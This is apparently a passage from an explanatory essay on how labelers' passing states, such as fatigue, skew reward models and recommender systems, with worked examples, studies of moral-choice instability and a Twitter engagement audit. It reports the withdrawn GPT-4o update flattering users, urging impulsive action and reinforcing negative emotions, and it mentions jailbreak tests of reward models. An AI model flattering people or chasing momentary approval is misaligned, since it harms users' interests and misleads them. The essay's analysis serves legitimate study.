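Mood could also explain the results, since someone who lost a coin flip might still be annoyed when she came back. But the results were similar among participants who took longer to return, almost a day on average, although splitting the sample made the comparison less precise. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch also acknowledge that people's expectations may have been slow to adjust. Someone who still had the coin flip in mind eight hours later would be disappointed again to face the noise, without misremembering anything.

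The second experiment, with 87 people in a laboratory, measured each person twice. In the first session, they flipped a coin, did five trials of the task and said how much more they would do. A week later, they did five more trials of the same version, now fully expecting it, and answered again. People with the quiet version were less willing to work than they had been in the first session, while people with the noisy version were more willing. This is what we would expect if surprise had distorted their first impressions and a second, unsurprising experience had partly corrected them.

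Trying something again under different conditions can correct a mistaken dislike that time alone doesn't. If Ruth read a long explanation on a free morning, she might learn that she enjoys them. But people who have decided that they dislike something often don't try it again. In a companion paper, Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong (2022) showed theoretically that someone with this bias relies too heavily on recent outcomes even after many experiences, and becomes lastingly pessimistic if losses weigh more than gains. Their experiments didn't test this result.

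The experiments show that, under controlled conditions, an impression can outlast the state that produced it, which makes that explanation of the West Point results more credible. But they involved surprise rather than fatigue, so they don't show that tiredness has an effect of the same size.

### Changing one's mind about kidneys

The most direct evidence on how unstable choices affect preference learning comes from *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a study of moral choices. Participants repeatedly chose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Each patient's description gave eight facts, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Each session had 60 pairs, and participants could complete up to five sessions, on average about 45 hours apart. The analysis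 covered the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. For these, the researchers measured how often a participant gave her less frequent answer. The average was between 6 and 20 per cent, depending on the pair, and was higher when different facts favoured different patients. These rates are lower than the chance that two of a participant's answers to the same pair differ. Someone who sees a pair ten times and chooses patient A eight times has given her less frequent answer 20 per cent of the time, but two of her ten answers picked at random have a 36 per cent chance of differing.

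Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session and checked how closely each person's models agreed. Agreement fell slightly as the sessions got further apart. They then split participants at the median on the stability of their answers and the stability of their models. This left 147 people who were stable on both, 153 who were unstable on both, and about 50 in each of the two groups that were stable on only one.

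AI models predicted the choices of the doubly unstable participants less accurately than those of the doubly stable ones. The error rate of a Bradley-Terry model trained on one person's choices was on average 16 percentage points higher for the doubly unstable group. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points, but this model made more errors than the Bradley-Terry model in every group.

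Some of this extra error is unavoidable. If a woman randomly gives her less frequent answer 20 per cent of the time, even a perfect description of her values will mispredict one answer in five. Her models will also vary between sessions, because each is fitted to only 60 noisy choices. The difference in error rates is therefore not evidence that anyone's values changed.

The researchers argue that the instability wasn't just random noise, because it was greater for people who found a pair difficult, used more of the facts or took longer to decide. But the link with difficulty doesn't support this. They measured difficulty by how close a person's implied scores for the two patients were, and under the Bradley-Terry formula, random error reverses choices most often when the scores are close.

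Predictions for the doubly unstable group got worse over time, which is better evidence of a real shift. The researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on the later ones. For three of the four sessions they could train on, errors became more common the further ahead the model had to predict, and for the fourth the trend fell just short of statistical significance. Constant random error would make predictions poor from the start, but not steadily worse. Growing carelessness could make them steadily worse, and so could a gradual change in what people thought mattered.

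The more stable participants also changed, relying on fewer of the eight facts as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues give two explanations, both of which predict the same choices. Participants may have grown mentally tired and considered only what mattered most to them, in which case a developer should probably give more weight to their early answers. Or they may have worked out what they thought by making the choices, in which case the later answers are better.

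Framing could also have contributed, because the researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the position of the patients each time to stop people from recognising a pair. A session took about 22 minutes, so a reversal within a session is much more likely to come from error, framing or fatigue than from a change of values. But the study's main measure of stability combines answers from within and between sessions.

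Keswani and colleagues conclude that even repeated choices don't show why a particular person changed her mind, and that developers need to collect people's reasons. They asked participants who finished all five sessions to explain their strategy, and these explanations did not always match the preferences their choices implied. Explanations are also open to attribution bias. A participant who was exhausted when she first considered the number of dependent children might later say, sincerely, that the number had never seemed important.

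## How a reward model turns passing states into a general preference

A reward model can learn a general preference that its labelers don't have, even if every one of them answers sincerely. The argument for this has four premises:

1. People judge answers in different internal states, and the state affects which answer they choose.
2. The training data don't record the state.
3. Some states supply more of the labels than their share of the occasions on which people use the assistant.
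4. The reward model gives each answer to a prompt a single score, fitted to all the labels together.

If these assumptions are true, the score depends on how many labels came from each state. A developer who collected more labels at night would get a different score, even if people's wants in each state stayed the same. The score would still depend on this mix if the sampling were even. Uneven sampling would also make the mix misrepresent the people who use the assistant.

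The single score is part of the standard design. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that aligning a system with a person's "rewards" assumes that preferences are static and don't depend on context. Lambert and colleagues trace the assumption to control engineering, where the same action in the same situation is supposed to produce the same reward. The comparisons used to train InstructGPT included no record of the labelers' states.

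Indirect evidence suggests that sampling is uneven. Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's assistant Copilot. On desktop computers, work was the leading topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Programming was more common than games on weekdays and less common at weekends, and questions about religion and philosophy rose in rank overnight. The study measured topics rather than users' states, but a developer who gathered ratings of philosophical answers would probably get many of them from people who were up late. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) found more late-night use among people who scored higher on a depression questionnaire, though the data couldn't establish why.

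### How the mix of labels reverses a preference

Suppose tiredness affects Ruth more than in the earlier examples. When tired, she prefers the short answer by 2 units, and when rested, she prefers the long one by 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, she picks the short answer 88 per cent of the time when tired and 27 per cent of the time when rested.

If 70 per cent of Ruth's labels come from tired moments, the overall share for the short answer is 0.7 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.269 = 0.697. The reward model can fit only this pooled share, which it does with a score gap of ln(0.697/0.303) = 0.83 in favour of the short answer. If Ruth wants the same things in each state as before but only 30 per cent of the labels come from tired moments, the share is 0.452 and the gap is -0.19, so the long answer gets the higher score.

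| Labels from tired moments | Share choosing the short answer | Fitted gap in favour of short | Average of Ruth's actual gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | +0.83 | +1.10 |
| 50% | 0.57 | +0.30 | +0.50 |
| 35% | 0.48 | -0.07 | +0.05 |
| 30% | 0.45 | -0.19 | -0.10 |

The last column assumes that a unit means the same in both states, and we can't confirm this from choices alone. If it does, the row for 35 per cent shows a separate error. The long answer gets the higher score, although the short one is slightly better for Ruth on average over these labels. The error arises because choice rates understate strong preferences. Doubling a gap from 1 to 2 raises the probability of choosing the preferred answer only from 73 to 88 per cent.

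Training the assistant can then exaggerate the result. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the ideal outcome: the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(βr), where r is its score and β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the assistant starts out giving short and long answers equally often. With β = 5, a gap of 0.83, which reflects a 70 per cent majority among the labels, makes it give the short answer 98 per cent of the time. A gap of -0.19 reduces that to 28 per cent.

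If the app asks for comparisons mostly at night, 70 per cent of Ruth's labels might come from when she is tired, even though she is tired for only 30 of every 100 answers she reads. Over 100 answers, always giving her short ones would leave her 10 units worse off than always giving her long ones (30 × 2 - 70 × 1 = -10). Always giving her long ones would leave her 60 units worse off than matching the length to her state. With these numbers, collecting labels at more representative times would recover 10 units of a 70-unit loss, and the other 60 come from using one score for both states.

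### The voting rule inside the reward model

Ruth's example has only two answers and two states, but Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a general result about what happens when people's choices depend on information the reward model doesn't have, which they call hidden context. Hidden context is usually the labeler's identity, but one of their examples is preferences that vary with the day of the week when the model isn't given the date. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also counts situational factors as hidden context, and a passing internal state fits the definition.

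Their theorem is that the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people choose it over the other answers. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Training adjusts an answer's score until its predicted win rate, averaged over all its rivals, equals its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by score also ranks them by actual win rate.

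For example, Ruth might be asked to rank four possible answers: a short one, a medium one, a long one and a link to a recorded lecture. She ranks them in that order when she is tired, but when rested she ranks them long, medium, lecture, short. In this example, 60 per cent of her labels come from tired moments, and there is no random error.

| Answer | Win rate when tired | Win rate when rested | Borda count |
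|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3/3 | 0/3 | 0.60 |
| Medium | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Long | 1/3 | 3/3 | 0.60 |
| Lecture | 0/3 | 1/3 | 0.13 |

The medium answer ranks first, although it is never her favourite and loses to the short answer in 60 per cent of comparisons. Halpern and colleagues note that answers do well under Borda count by being widely acceptable, and that critics have long complained that it tends to reward blandness. The outcome also depends on which answers the developer includes. Without the lecture, the counts are 0.6 for short, 0.5 for medium and 0.4 for long, so the short answer wins.

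The compromise isn't always a good one. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case with three queries and three strategies in which one strategy has the highest total utility but isn't the best for any single query. Borda count fails to select that strategy because it uses only the rankings, not the size of the differences in utility.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs of answers drawn at random, and a separate score for each answer that training can set freely. Real developers have only a few comparisons for each prompt, and their reward models are neural networks, which generalize from one answer to others. Borda count is therefore the target of training, and an actual reward model may rank an answer higher or lower than Borda count would.

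Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the learned ranking agrees with expected utility if the hidden context disturbs each answer's utility independently and with the same distribution (plus a mild technical condition). Expected utility here is an answer's average utility over the hidden contexts. Fatigue would meet the condition if it only made Ruth misjudge each answer at random. But tiredness lowers the value of long answers in particular, and of all long answers together, so it doesn't meet the condition.

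A reward model can neglect what people need in a rare state, even when the stakes are high. In the paper's opening example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This spares the majority a small annoyance but does much greater harm to the minority. Someone having a panic attack is in a similar position to those students. If such moments supply 1 per cent of the labels, the score hardly reflects how much a calm, simple answer matters to people in that state.

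More data of the same kind can't fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method of turning comparisons into scores can always recover the ranking by expected utility, even with unlimited comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for as few as two answers and two types of user, unless the developer has information about who gave each label. If we treat the types of user as states of one user, the same problem appears in the 35 per cent row of Ruth's table, where a share of 0.48 for the short answer doesn't show whether the short or the long answer is better for her on average.

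A different voting rule wouldn't remove the dependence on the mix either. Some developers replace the individual labels with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues explain that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats in head-to-head majority votes. *Differential Voting* (2026) proposes training objectives that approximate Copeland and another rule, Kemeny, and compares them on simulated data with varying mixtures of hidden contexts. In the four-answer example, Copeland would choose the short answer because tired moments supplied most of the labels. It would choose the long answer if rested moments had supplied most of them.

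The mix is harmless where the states agree. If Ruth prefers a correct answer to a wrong one whether she is tired or rested, the correct answer has the higher Borda count whatever proportion of the labels comes from each state. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) applies the theorem to preferences that a whole crowd shares. But one state can also determine the entire ranking, and with four answers and no ties, it always does once it supplies more than three-quarters of the labels.

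Siththaranjan and colleagues observed pooling in a real dataset, where the hidden context was the instruction given to labelers. Anthropic had collected half of the comparisons by asking which answer was more helpful and half by asking which was less harmful. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52 per cent of these prompts, compared with 4 per cent for a model trained on the harmlessness labels and 25 per cent for a model trained on both.

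They also built a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one, and used these ranges to calculate how much of the variation in utility the visible text explained. For one version of the model, the figure was 89 per cent with the helpfulness labels, 77 per cent with the harmlessness labels and 53 per cent with both. A developer could use a low figure as a warning that something unrecorded is affecting the labels, but it wouldn't show whether the cause was fatigue, differences between people or unclear instructions.

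### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is the best-known case in which quick ratings may have made a widely used assistant worse. OpenAI says it trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and that the weights on these signals shape the model's behaviour. It believes the changes in the update together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the newly added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably increased the flattery further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

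The updated model also urged people to act impulsively and reinforced their negative emotions. Momentary wants and stable values easily conflict in such cases. A man who is furious with his brother may welcome a reply that agrees with everything he says, then regret a week later that he acted on it. But OpenAI published no evidence that users changed their minds in this way. Showing this would have required asking the same people about the same replies after their anger had passed.

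OpenAI's tests before the launch had a similar weakness to the ratings. The company gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, and the results were favourable. If quick approval is a misleading training signal, measuring more of it is unlikely to expose the mistake. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the launch.

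Several other explanations remain. Weakening the primary signal might have been enough to allow the flattery, whatever the ratings contained. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The users who press rating buttons may differ from those who don't. Some people may also enjoy flattery in every mood, so their ratings would have reflected a lasting taste. They might still reject the flattery if they knew it was insincere, but then the problem would be missing information rather than a passing state.

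It isn't clear how new the thumbs data were. OpenAI described them as an additional signal in this update, but *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* mentions them as a normal part of how the company teaches its models. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose reaction appears in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, understood the update to be the first to use an additional reward based on them, and thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

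The episode is therefore reasonable evidence that giving momentary approval more influence can make an assistant worse, but weak evidence that users' passing states were the reason.

More direct evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examined more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. The researchers looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make value judgements on the user's behalf or take over personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, but the rate was well below average when there were signs that a user had already acted, or judged something, against their own values. Those signs often included regret, as when people sent messages Claude had drafted and then felt the words weren't theirs.

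This is the pattern we would expect if people approve first and regret later. But the researchers compared different conversations, not the same person's ratings before and after. Part of the result is also nearly automatic, since people who say they regret following advice will rate it badly. And users who had come to believe something false gave above-average ratings, presumably because they hadn't found out it was false.

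The same researchers tested whether a reward model would pass this approval on to an assistant. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out such behaviour, sampled 32 answers to each and picked the ones that a standard Anthropic reward model scored highest. Picking by score did not change the rate of the worrying behaviour much. That reward model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so other training signals may have offset whatever it would have learned from users' ratings. The result fits OpenAI's account, in which flattery became a problem after the signal restraining it weakened.

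In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight participants rate their chatbot conversations immediately and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation arriving by email. Participants rated 71 of the 182 conversations a second time. When trust ratings changed, they usually fell. Participants attributed this more to checking the advice and reconsidering their options than to the passage of time. Delayed ratings can therefore differ from immediate ones for reasons unrelated to the person's internal state.

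### When the state matters less

People often mention their state in the prompt, so the reward model can take it into account if the training data contain enough similar prompts. If Ruth had written "I'm exhausted, just give me the definition", the model could have learned that short answers suit prompts like that one, but she never mentioned being tired. In the case where 70 of every 100 labels come from tired moments, if half of the tired prompts mention tiredness, the remaining prompts still favour the short answer, by 0.40 instead of 0.83. About three-quarters of the tired prompts would have to mention it for the rest to favour the long answer.

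The objection is much weaker for hired labelers. They often judge answers to a prompt that somebody else wrote, so any clues in the prompt are about the writer's state, not the labeler's. A labeler near the end of a shift may prefer the short answer even if the person who wrote the prompt was wide awake.

Most requests also involve no strong urge. If someone asks why a program crashes, the correct diagnosis is the better answer whatever their mood. Costa-Gomes and colleagues cite an OpenAI analysis in which practical guidance, information and writing made up about 77 per cent of ChatGPT conversations. *Who's in Charge?* found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in roughly 1 in 300 Claude conversations.

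This reply works when people have a clear preference in their ordinary state. Suppose only 10 per cent of labels come from tired people, who prefer the short answer by 2. If rested people prefer the long answer by 1, the short answer gets 33 per cent of the labels and the long one easily wins. But if rested people prefer the long answer by only 0.1, the short answer gets 52 per cent, and a tenth of the labels has reversed the ranking. Preferences about length, warmth and tone are often this slight, and they affect answers on every subject. Tiredness is also far more common than a crisis, so the rarity of strong emotion is weak evidence of how often milder states affect labels.

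Averaging over many people removes random error, but not an influence that pushes most of them the same way. With 100 labels, Ruth's share of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.05. A million labels from people like her would reduce that to about 0.0005, but the developer would still be estimating the wrong quantity.

The effects of passing states do partly cancel if they push people in opposite directions. Tiredness might make half of people want less detail and the other half want more help. Suppose rested people prefer the long answer by 1 unit, and tiredness moves half of them 3 units towards the short answer and the other half 3 units towards the long one. If 70 per cent of labels come from tired moments, the long answer still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 1 to about 0.43. Only data on people's states could show whether their reactions to tiredness really vary this much.

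### Evidence on labelers' states

No published experiment appears to test how a labeler's mood, fatigue or the time of day affects the preference labels used to train a reward model. The premise that passing states affect these labels therefore rests on the experiments with snacks and similar choices, and on a few studies of related kinds of labeling.

People change their answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68 per cent. Agreement was 74 per cent where they had first called one answer much better and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better. Nobody recorded the participants' states, and random error could explain the overall figure, since a person who picks her favourite 80 per cent of the time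 will agree with herself 68 per cent of the time.

The researchers then trained and tested their model only on the "much better" judgements, because these were more consistent. That is sensible if the inconsistency is noise, but if it comes from people's passing states, this step may discard many of the choices that would have revealed the problem.

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) analyzed labels that each had a time stamp, which preference datasets usually lack. Three students labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.98 for tweets all three labeled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for tweets they labeled more than a day apart. As the work went on, two of the students more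 often gave long runs of the same label, which can be a sign of fatigue.

Fatigue isn't the only explanation. The tweets labeled far apart came mostly from the later batches, when the students had coursework deadlines. The near-perfect agreement on tweets labeled within a minute of each other might also mean the students were working side by side. The study measured whether three people agreed on a tweet's sentiment, not whether one person's preferences changed. Labeling speed had no clear connection with agreement, so developers may not be able to find tired labelers just by looking for fast ones.

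In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), crowd workers who tagged hateful tweets told interviewers that their mood that day could influence their labels. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes a system that chooses labelers by mood and fatigue, but the mood data came from a simulation with assumptions about how mood varies over the day, so it isn't evidence that real labelers behave this way.

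A developer could easily test this directly by showing labelers some of the same pairs early and late in a shift, in random order, and asking each time how tired they were. If many labelers chose shorter or more agreeable answers more often late in the shift, random error would be an unlikely explanation. We know that unrecorded states could reverse a learned preference, but we won't know how often they do until someone runs such a test.

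## Models of users whose choices and judgements disagree

Someone can watch videos for an hour and say afterwards that she wishes she had stopped after twenty minutes. A model that gives each video a single score can't represent this, because it treats the last forty minutes as further evidence that she liked what she saw. The problem is most familiar from recommender systems, the programs that decide which videos, posts or products a person sees. Many aim to increase engagement, meaning observed use such as clicks, session length and repeat visits. Several researchers have instead modelled users whose choices conflict with their own judgements, and asked what kinds of data would reveal the conflict.

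### Watching for longer than one wants

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a video platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl, although the guest hoped someone would take it away. Their model divides each user into an impulsive system and a reflective one, a division economists also use to explain present bias.

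Suppose Ruth opens a video app after dinner. Each video is worth v to her reflective system while she is still interested, and after each one her interest continues with probability q. To watch a video, she gives up W, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time. Each video has a probability p of appealing to her impulsive system, in which case she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

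Her session has two phases. While she is still interested, she watches one video for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The average is 1 + q + q² + ... = 1/(1-q) videos, each with a net value of v - W. Once her interest has run out, she leaves as soon as a video fails to appeal to her impulsive system. The chance that she watches at least one more is p, at least two more p², and so on, which gives an average of p/(1-p) extra videos. She gets nothing from these and loses W on each. Adding the two phases together gives

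expected utility = (v-W)/(1-q) - pW/(1-p)

expected session length = 1/(1-q) + p/(1-p).

If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, Ruth wants to watch five videos on average, whatever the value of p.

| Moreishness p | Extra videos | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The platform can measure session length but not utility. Suppose it changes its selection of videos and Ruth's average session grows from five videos to nine. If the new videos hold her interest for longer, with q up to 8/9 and p at 0, she wants all nine and her utility has risen from 5 to 9. If they are no better but more moreish, with p at 0.8, her utility has fallen from 5 to 1. Neither v nor W appears in the formula for session length, so the platform can't infer her utility from how long she stays. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform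 cares only about its users' welfare, which shows that it can mistake longer sessions for higher utility even when welfare and profit don't conflict.

The model also explains why a heavy user might suddenly quit. Ruth's reflective system can't end a session while impulse keeps her watching, but it does determine whether she opens the app, based on how her sessions usually go. As p rises toward 5/6, her sessions approach ten videos and their value to her approaches zero, while the platform's figures steadily improve. Above 5/6, opening the app would leave her worse off on average, so she stops using it and her session length drops from ten to zero. When only moreishness varies, session length therefore peaks at the level where the user gains nothing.

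Users wouldn't all quit at once, because some have more valuable uses for their time than others. With the same videos, someone whose time is worth 1.5 per video would leave when p passed 0.625, while someone whose time is worth 0.5 would stay until p was about 0.94. Average session length among the remaining users could keep rising as others left. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest also tracking the number of users, since longer sessions among fewer users are a warning sign.

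All this assumes that people accurately predict how much they will watch in a session. If Ruth expects to watch six videos and always watches eleven, she may keep opening the app long after it has stopped being worth her time.

Making content more moreish can leave people better off, because what appeals to impulse is often enjoyable on reflection too. Suppose each video's value v rises with its moreishness p, so that v = 2 + p. Ruth's utility is then 5 on a platform with no moreishness (p = 0) and peaks at about 6.5 when p is 0.55. It falls to zero when p is about 0.9, where her sessions average 14.5 videos.

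Session length can also mislead when users aren't acting on impulse. Suppose each part of a clear tutorial is worth 3 and Ruth needs two parts on average, for a net gain of 4. With a padded version, she might need five parts worth 1.5 each, for a net gain of 2.5. Judged by session length, the padded version looks much better, as would an AI assistant that spread one answer over several turns.

A platform could estimate moreishness by asking people how long they had wanted to stay. If Ruth wanted to watch five videos and watched nine, her four extra videos give p/(1-p) = 4, so p = 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimizing this regretted use, because it is also zero for people who never open the app.

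### When choices and ratings disagree

A platform that collects ratings as well as choices can look for systematic differences between them. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two values for each user. Enrichment is the benefit the user gets from it, and temptation is its immediate appeal apart from that benefit. Both values affect choices and ratings, but in different proportions.

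Suppose enrichment has a weight of 0.3 when Ruth chooses and 0.7 when she rates, and temptation has the remaining weight each time. Item A is a documentary and item B is a celebrity gossip show.

| Item | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8 | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.2 | 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.8 |

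Offered both, Ruth picks B, but if she watches and rates each one, she rates A higher. Someone who knew the weights and both scores for an option could calculate its two values. Enrichment is (0.7 × rating - 0.3 × choice)/0.4, which for A is (4.34 - 1.14)/0.4 = 8. If the weights were the same for choosing and rating, the two scores would be identical and the ratings would add no information.

Real platforms see which item a person picked but not her choice scores, and they don't know the weights. Without the weights, Ruth's four scores are equally consistent with her choices depending only on temptation and her ratings only on enrichment, which would make A's enrichment 6.2 and B's 4.8. Anwar and colleagues estimate the weights along with everything else by making further assumptions, such as that individual tastes vary around a common level of enrichment and temptation for each item.

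The model's most important assumption is that everyone gives enrichment more weight when rating than when choosing, because rating usually takes more thought. Swapping the labels "enrichment" and "temptation" along with their weights would not change the choices and ratings the model predicts, so without this assumption, we couldn't tell from the data which of the two values is the beneficial one.

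The assumption that ratings are less impulsive than choices is reasonable for a film someone rates the next day. It is less reasonable when a furious man gives a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees with him, since that rating may be as impulsive as his choice of what to read. Attribution bias can distort even a considered rating. Someone who was exhausted while watching a documentary may rate it low the next day, after plenty of thought, because she attributes how she felt to the film.

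Even a platform that knew how enriching each item was shouldn't always recommend the most enriching one, because the user may not choose it. One of the three researchers ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The same person finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

The best recommendation therefore depends on what else the user could do. Suppose Ruth's alternative to watching something is an online casino with an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 6, which gives it a choice score of 4.5. If the platform recommends only A, she will gamble, because A's choice score is 3.8. If it recommends B, she will watch B and get an enrichment of 3 instead of 1. But if her alternative is to revise for her exam, with an enrichment of 9, a temptation of 1 and a choice score of 3.4, either item would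 draw her away from something better. The platform should then recommend something less tempting, or nothing. Adding an option can also do harm. If Ruth would have watched A, offering B as well reduces her enrichment from 8 to 3.

Anwar and colleagues prove that, if a platform knows everything except which alternative the user has at that moment, its best strategy is to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment in the current round. In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this strategy did better than recommending by ratings, clicks, enrichment alone or temptation alone. When the alternatives were tempting and not very enriching, recommending by clicks did better than recommending by ratings because it kept people away from the alternatives.

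They also used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings by about 201,000 people. MovieLens doesn't record which films people chose from, so the researchers simulated the choices from the dates of the ratings. They assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings, estimated the remaining quantities, and simulated 50 rounds of film-watching. Their strategy produced more enrichment than recommending by ratings or by clicks, though they show the size of the difference only in a chart.

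This test is weak evidence that the method would benefit real people. The researchers treated their estimates as the true values in the simulated world, and they proved that their strategy is best for a platform that knows those values. The test shows that the method can run on real ratings, but it did not measure whether people watched the recommended films or were glad of the recommendations.

### Return visits as evidence of value

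Whether people come back may be better evidence of value than how long they stay. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, assume that a session affects later visits in two ways. Its moreishness makes the user likelier to return very soon, but the effect fades quickly. Its usefulness has an effect that fades slowly. In their model, the rate at which a user returns is a base rate plus a contribution from each past session. The contribution of a session that took place t days ago is

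α₁β₁ × exp(-β₁t) + α₂β₂ × exp(-β₂t).

Here α₁ and α₂ are the average numbers of visits that the session prompts through moreishness and usefulness, and β₁ and β₂ are the rates at which the two effects fade.

Suppose β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, as in most of the researchers' simulations. A moreish session has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, and a useful one has these values swapped. Each prompts half a visit on average, so a count of visits wouldn't distinguish them. But immediately afterwards, the moreish session adds 1.7 visits a day to the user's rate of return and the useful one adds 0.8. Two days later, the moreish session adds about 0.014 and the useful one about 0.054, nearly four times as much. A platform could estimate how useful different kinds of content are to people by comparing how soon they return after each kind.

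Agarwal and colleagues prove that both effects can be identified from the timing of visits if they fade at different speeds and some further conditions hold. One is that what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before. Ordinary recommenders would tend to violate this condition because they adapt to each visit.

The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data generated from their own model. It recovered the simulated user's preferences well when the moreish effect faded much faster than the useful one, but the errors were very large when both faded at the same speed. That experiment used about a million sessions for one simulated user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many, so a platform would have to pool data from people who behave alike, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest.

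The inference can fail where it matters most, when particular content strengthens a lasting compulsion. The effect of that content on return visits may fade as slowly as that of useful content, or more slowly, and the method treats the slower effect as usefulness by assumption. For example, a smoker who has gone back to the same shop every day for thirty years would appear to be a very satisfied customer. A general habit, such as opening an app every morning regardless of what it showed the day before, causes little error because it mainly raises the base rate of visits. Agarwal and colleagues say that they don't model long-term addiction, and that people may keep returning while their goals go unmet. They expect the method to work better than engagement on average, since other studies have found that people stay longer with services that are useful to them.

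People may also stop returning because a service has worked. If Ruth passes her exam and no longer needs an explanation of p-values, her absence is not a sign that the earlier explanations were poor.

Return visits can lag behind what people want, too. Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, model interest as something that use depletes and breaks restore. After each visit, the model multiplies the user's visiting rate by 1 - α + βz, where z is her current interest from 0 to 1, α is the natural decline in visits and β is the quality of the recommendations. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.4, the rate keeps rising until z falls below 0.5, so a user whose interest has dropped from 1 to 0.6 is still visiting more often. In this model, use can fall sharply because she has had enough for now, even if the quality of the content and her values haven't changed. Saig and Rosenfeld aim to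 schedule breaks that increase long-term engagement, which is a different goal from increasing how much people benefit from it.

AI companies also use return visits. OpenAI writes in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. It says it cares more about whether users did what they came to do than about clicks or time spent. Monthly returns are probably better evidence of usefulness than the length of a conversation, but a person may also return every night because the assistant reliably agrees with them.

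### What Twitter users wanted to see

The strongest evidence that engagement and judgement diverge in practice comes from an audit of Twitter (now X), *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 806 users in February 2023. For each user, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including what emotions it expressed and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

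The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the most recent tweets. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers varied among the most recent tweets.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the tweet expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 | -0.18 |

The algorithm's tweets were also more partisan (by 0.24) and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and they made readers feel worse about those opponents (by 0.17). When the researchers had the language model GPT-4 judge the tweets in place of the readers, the results were in the same direction.

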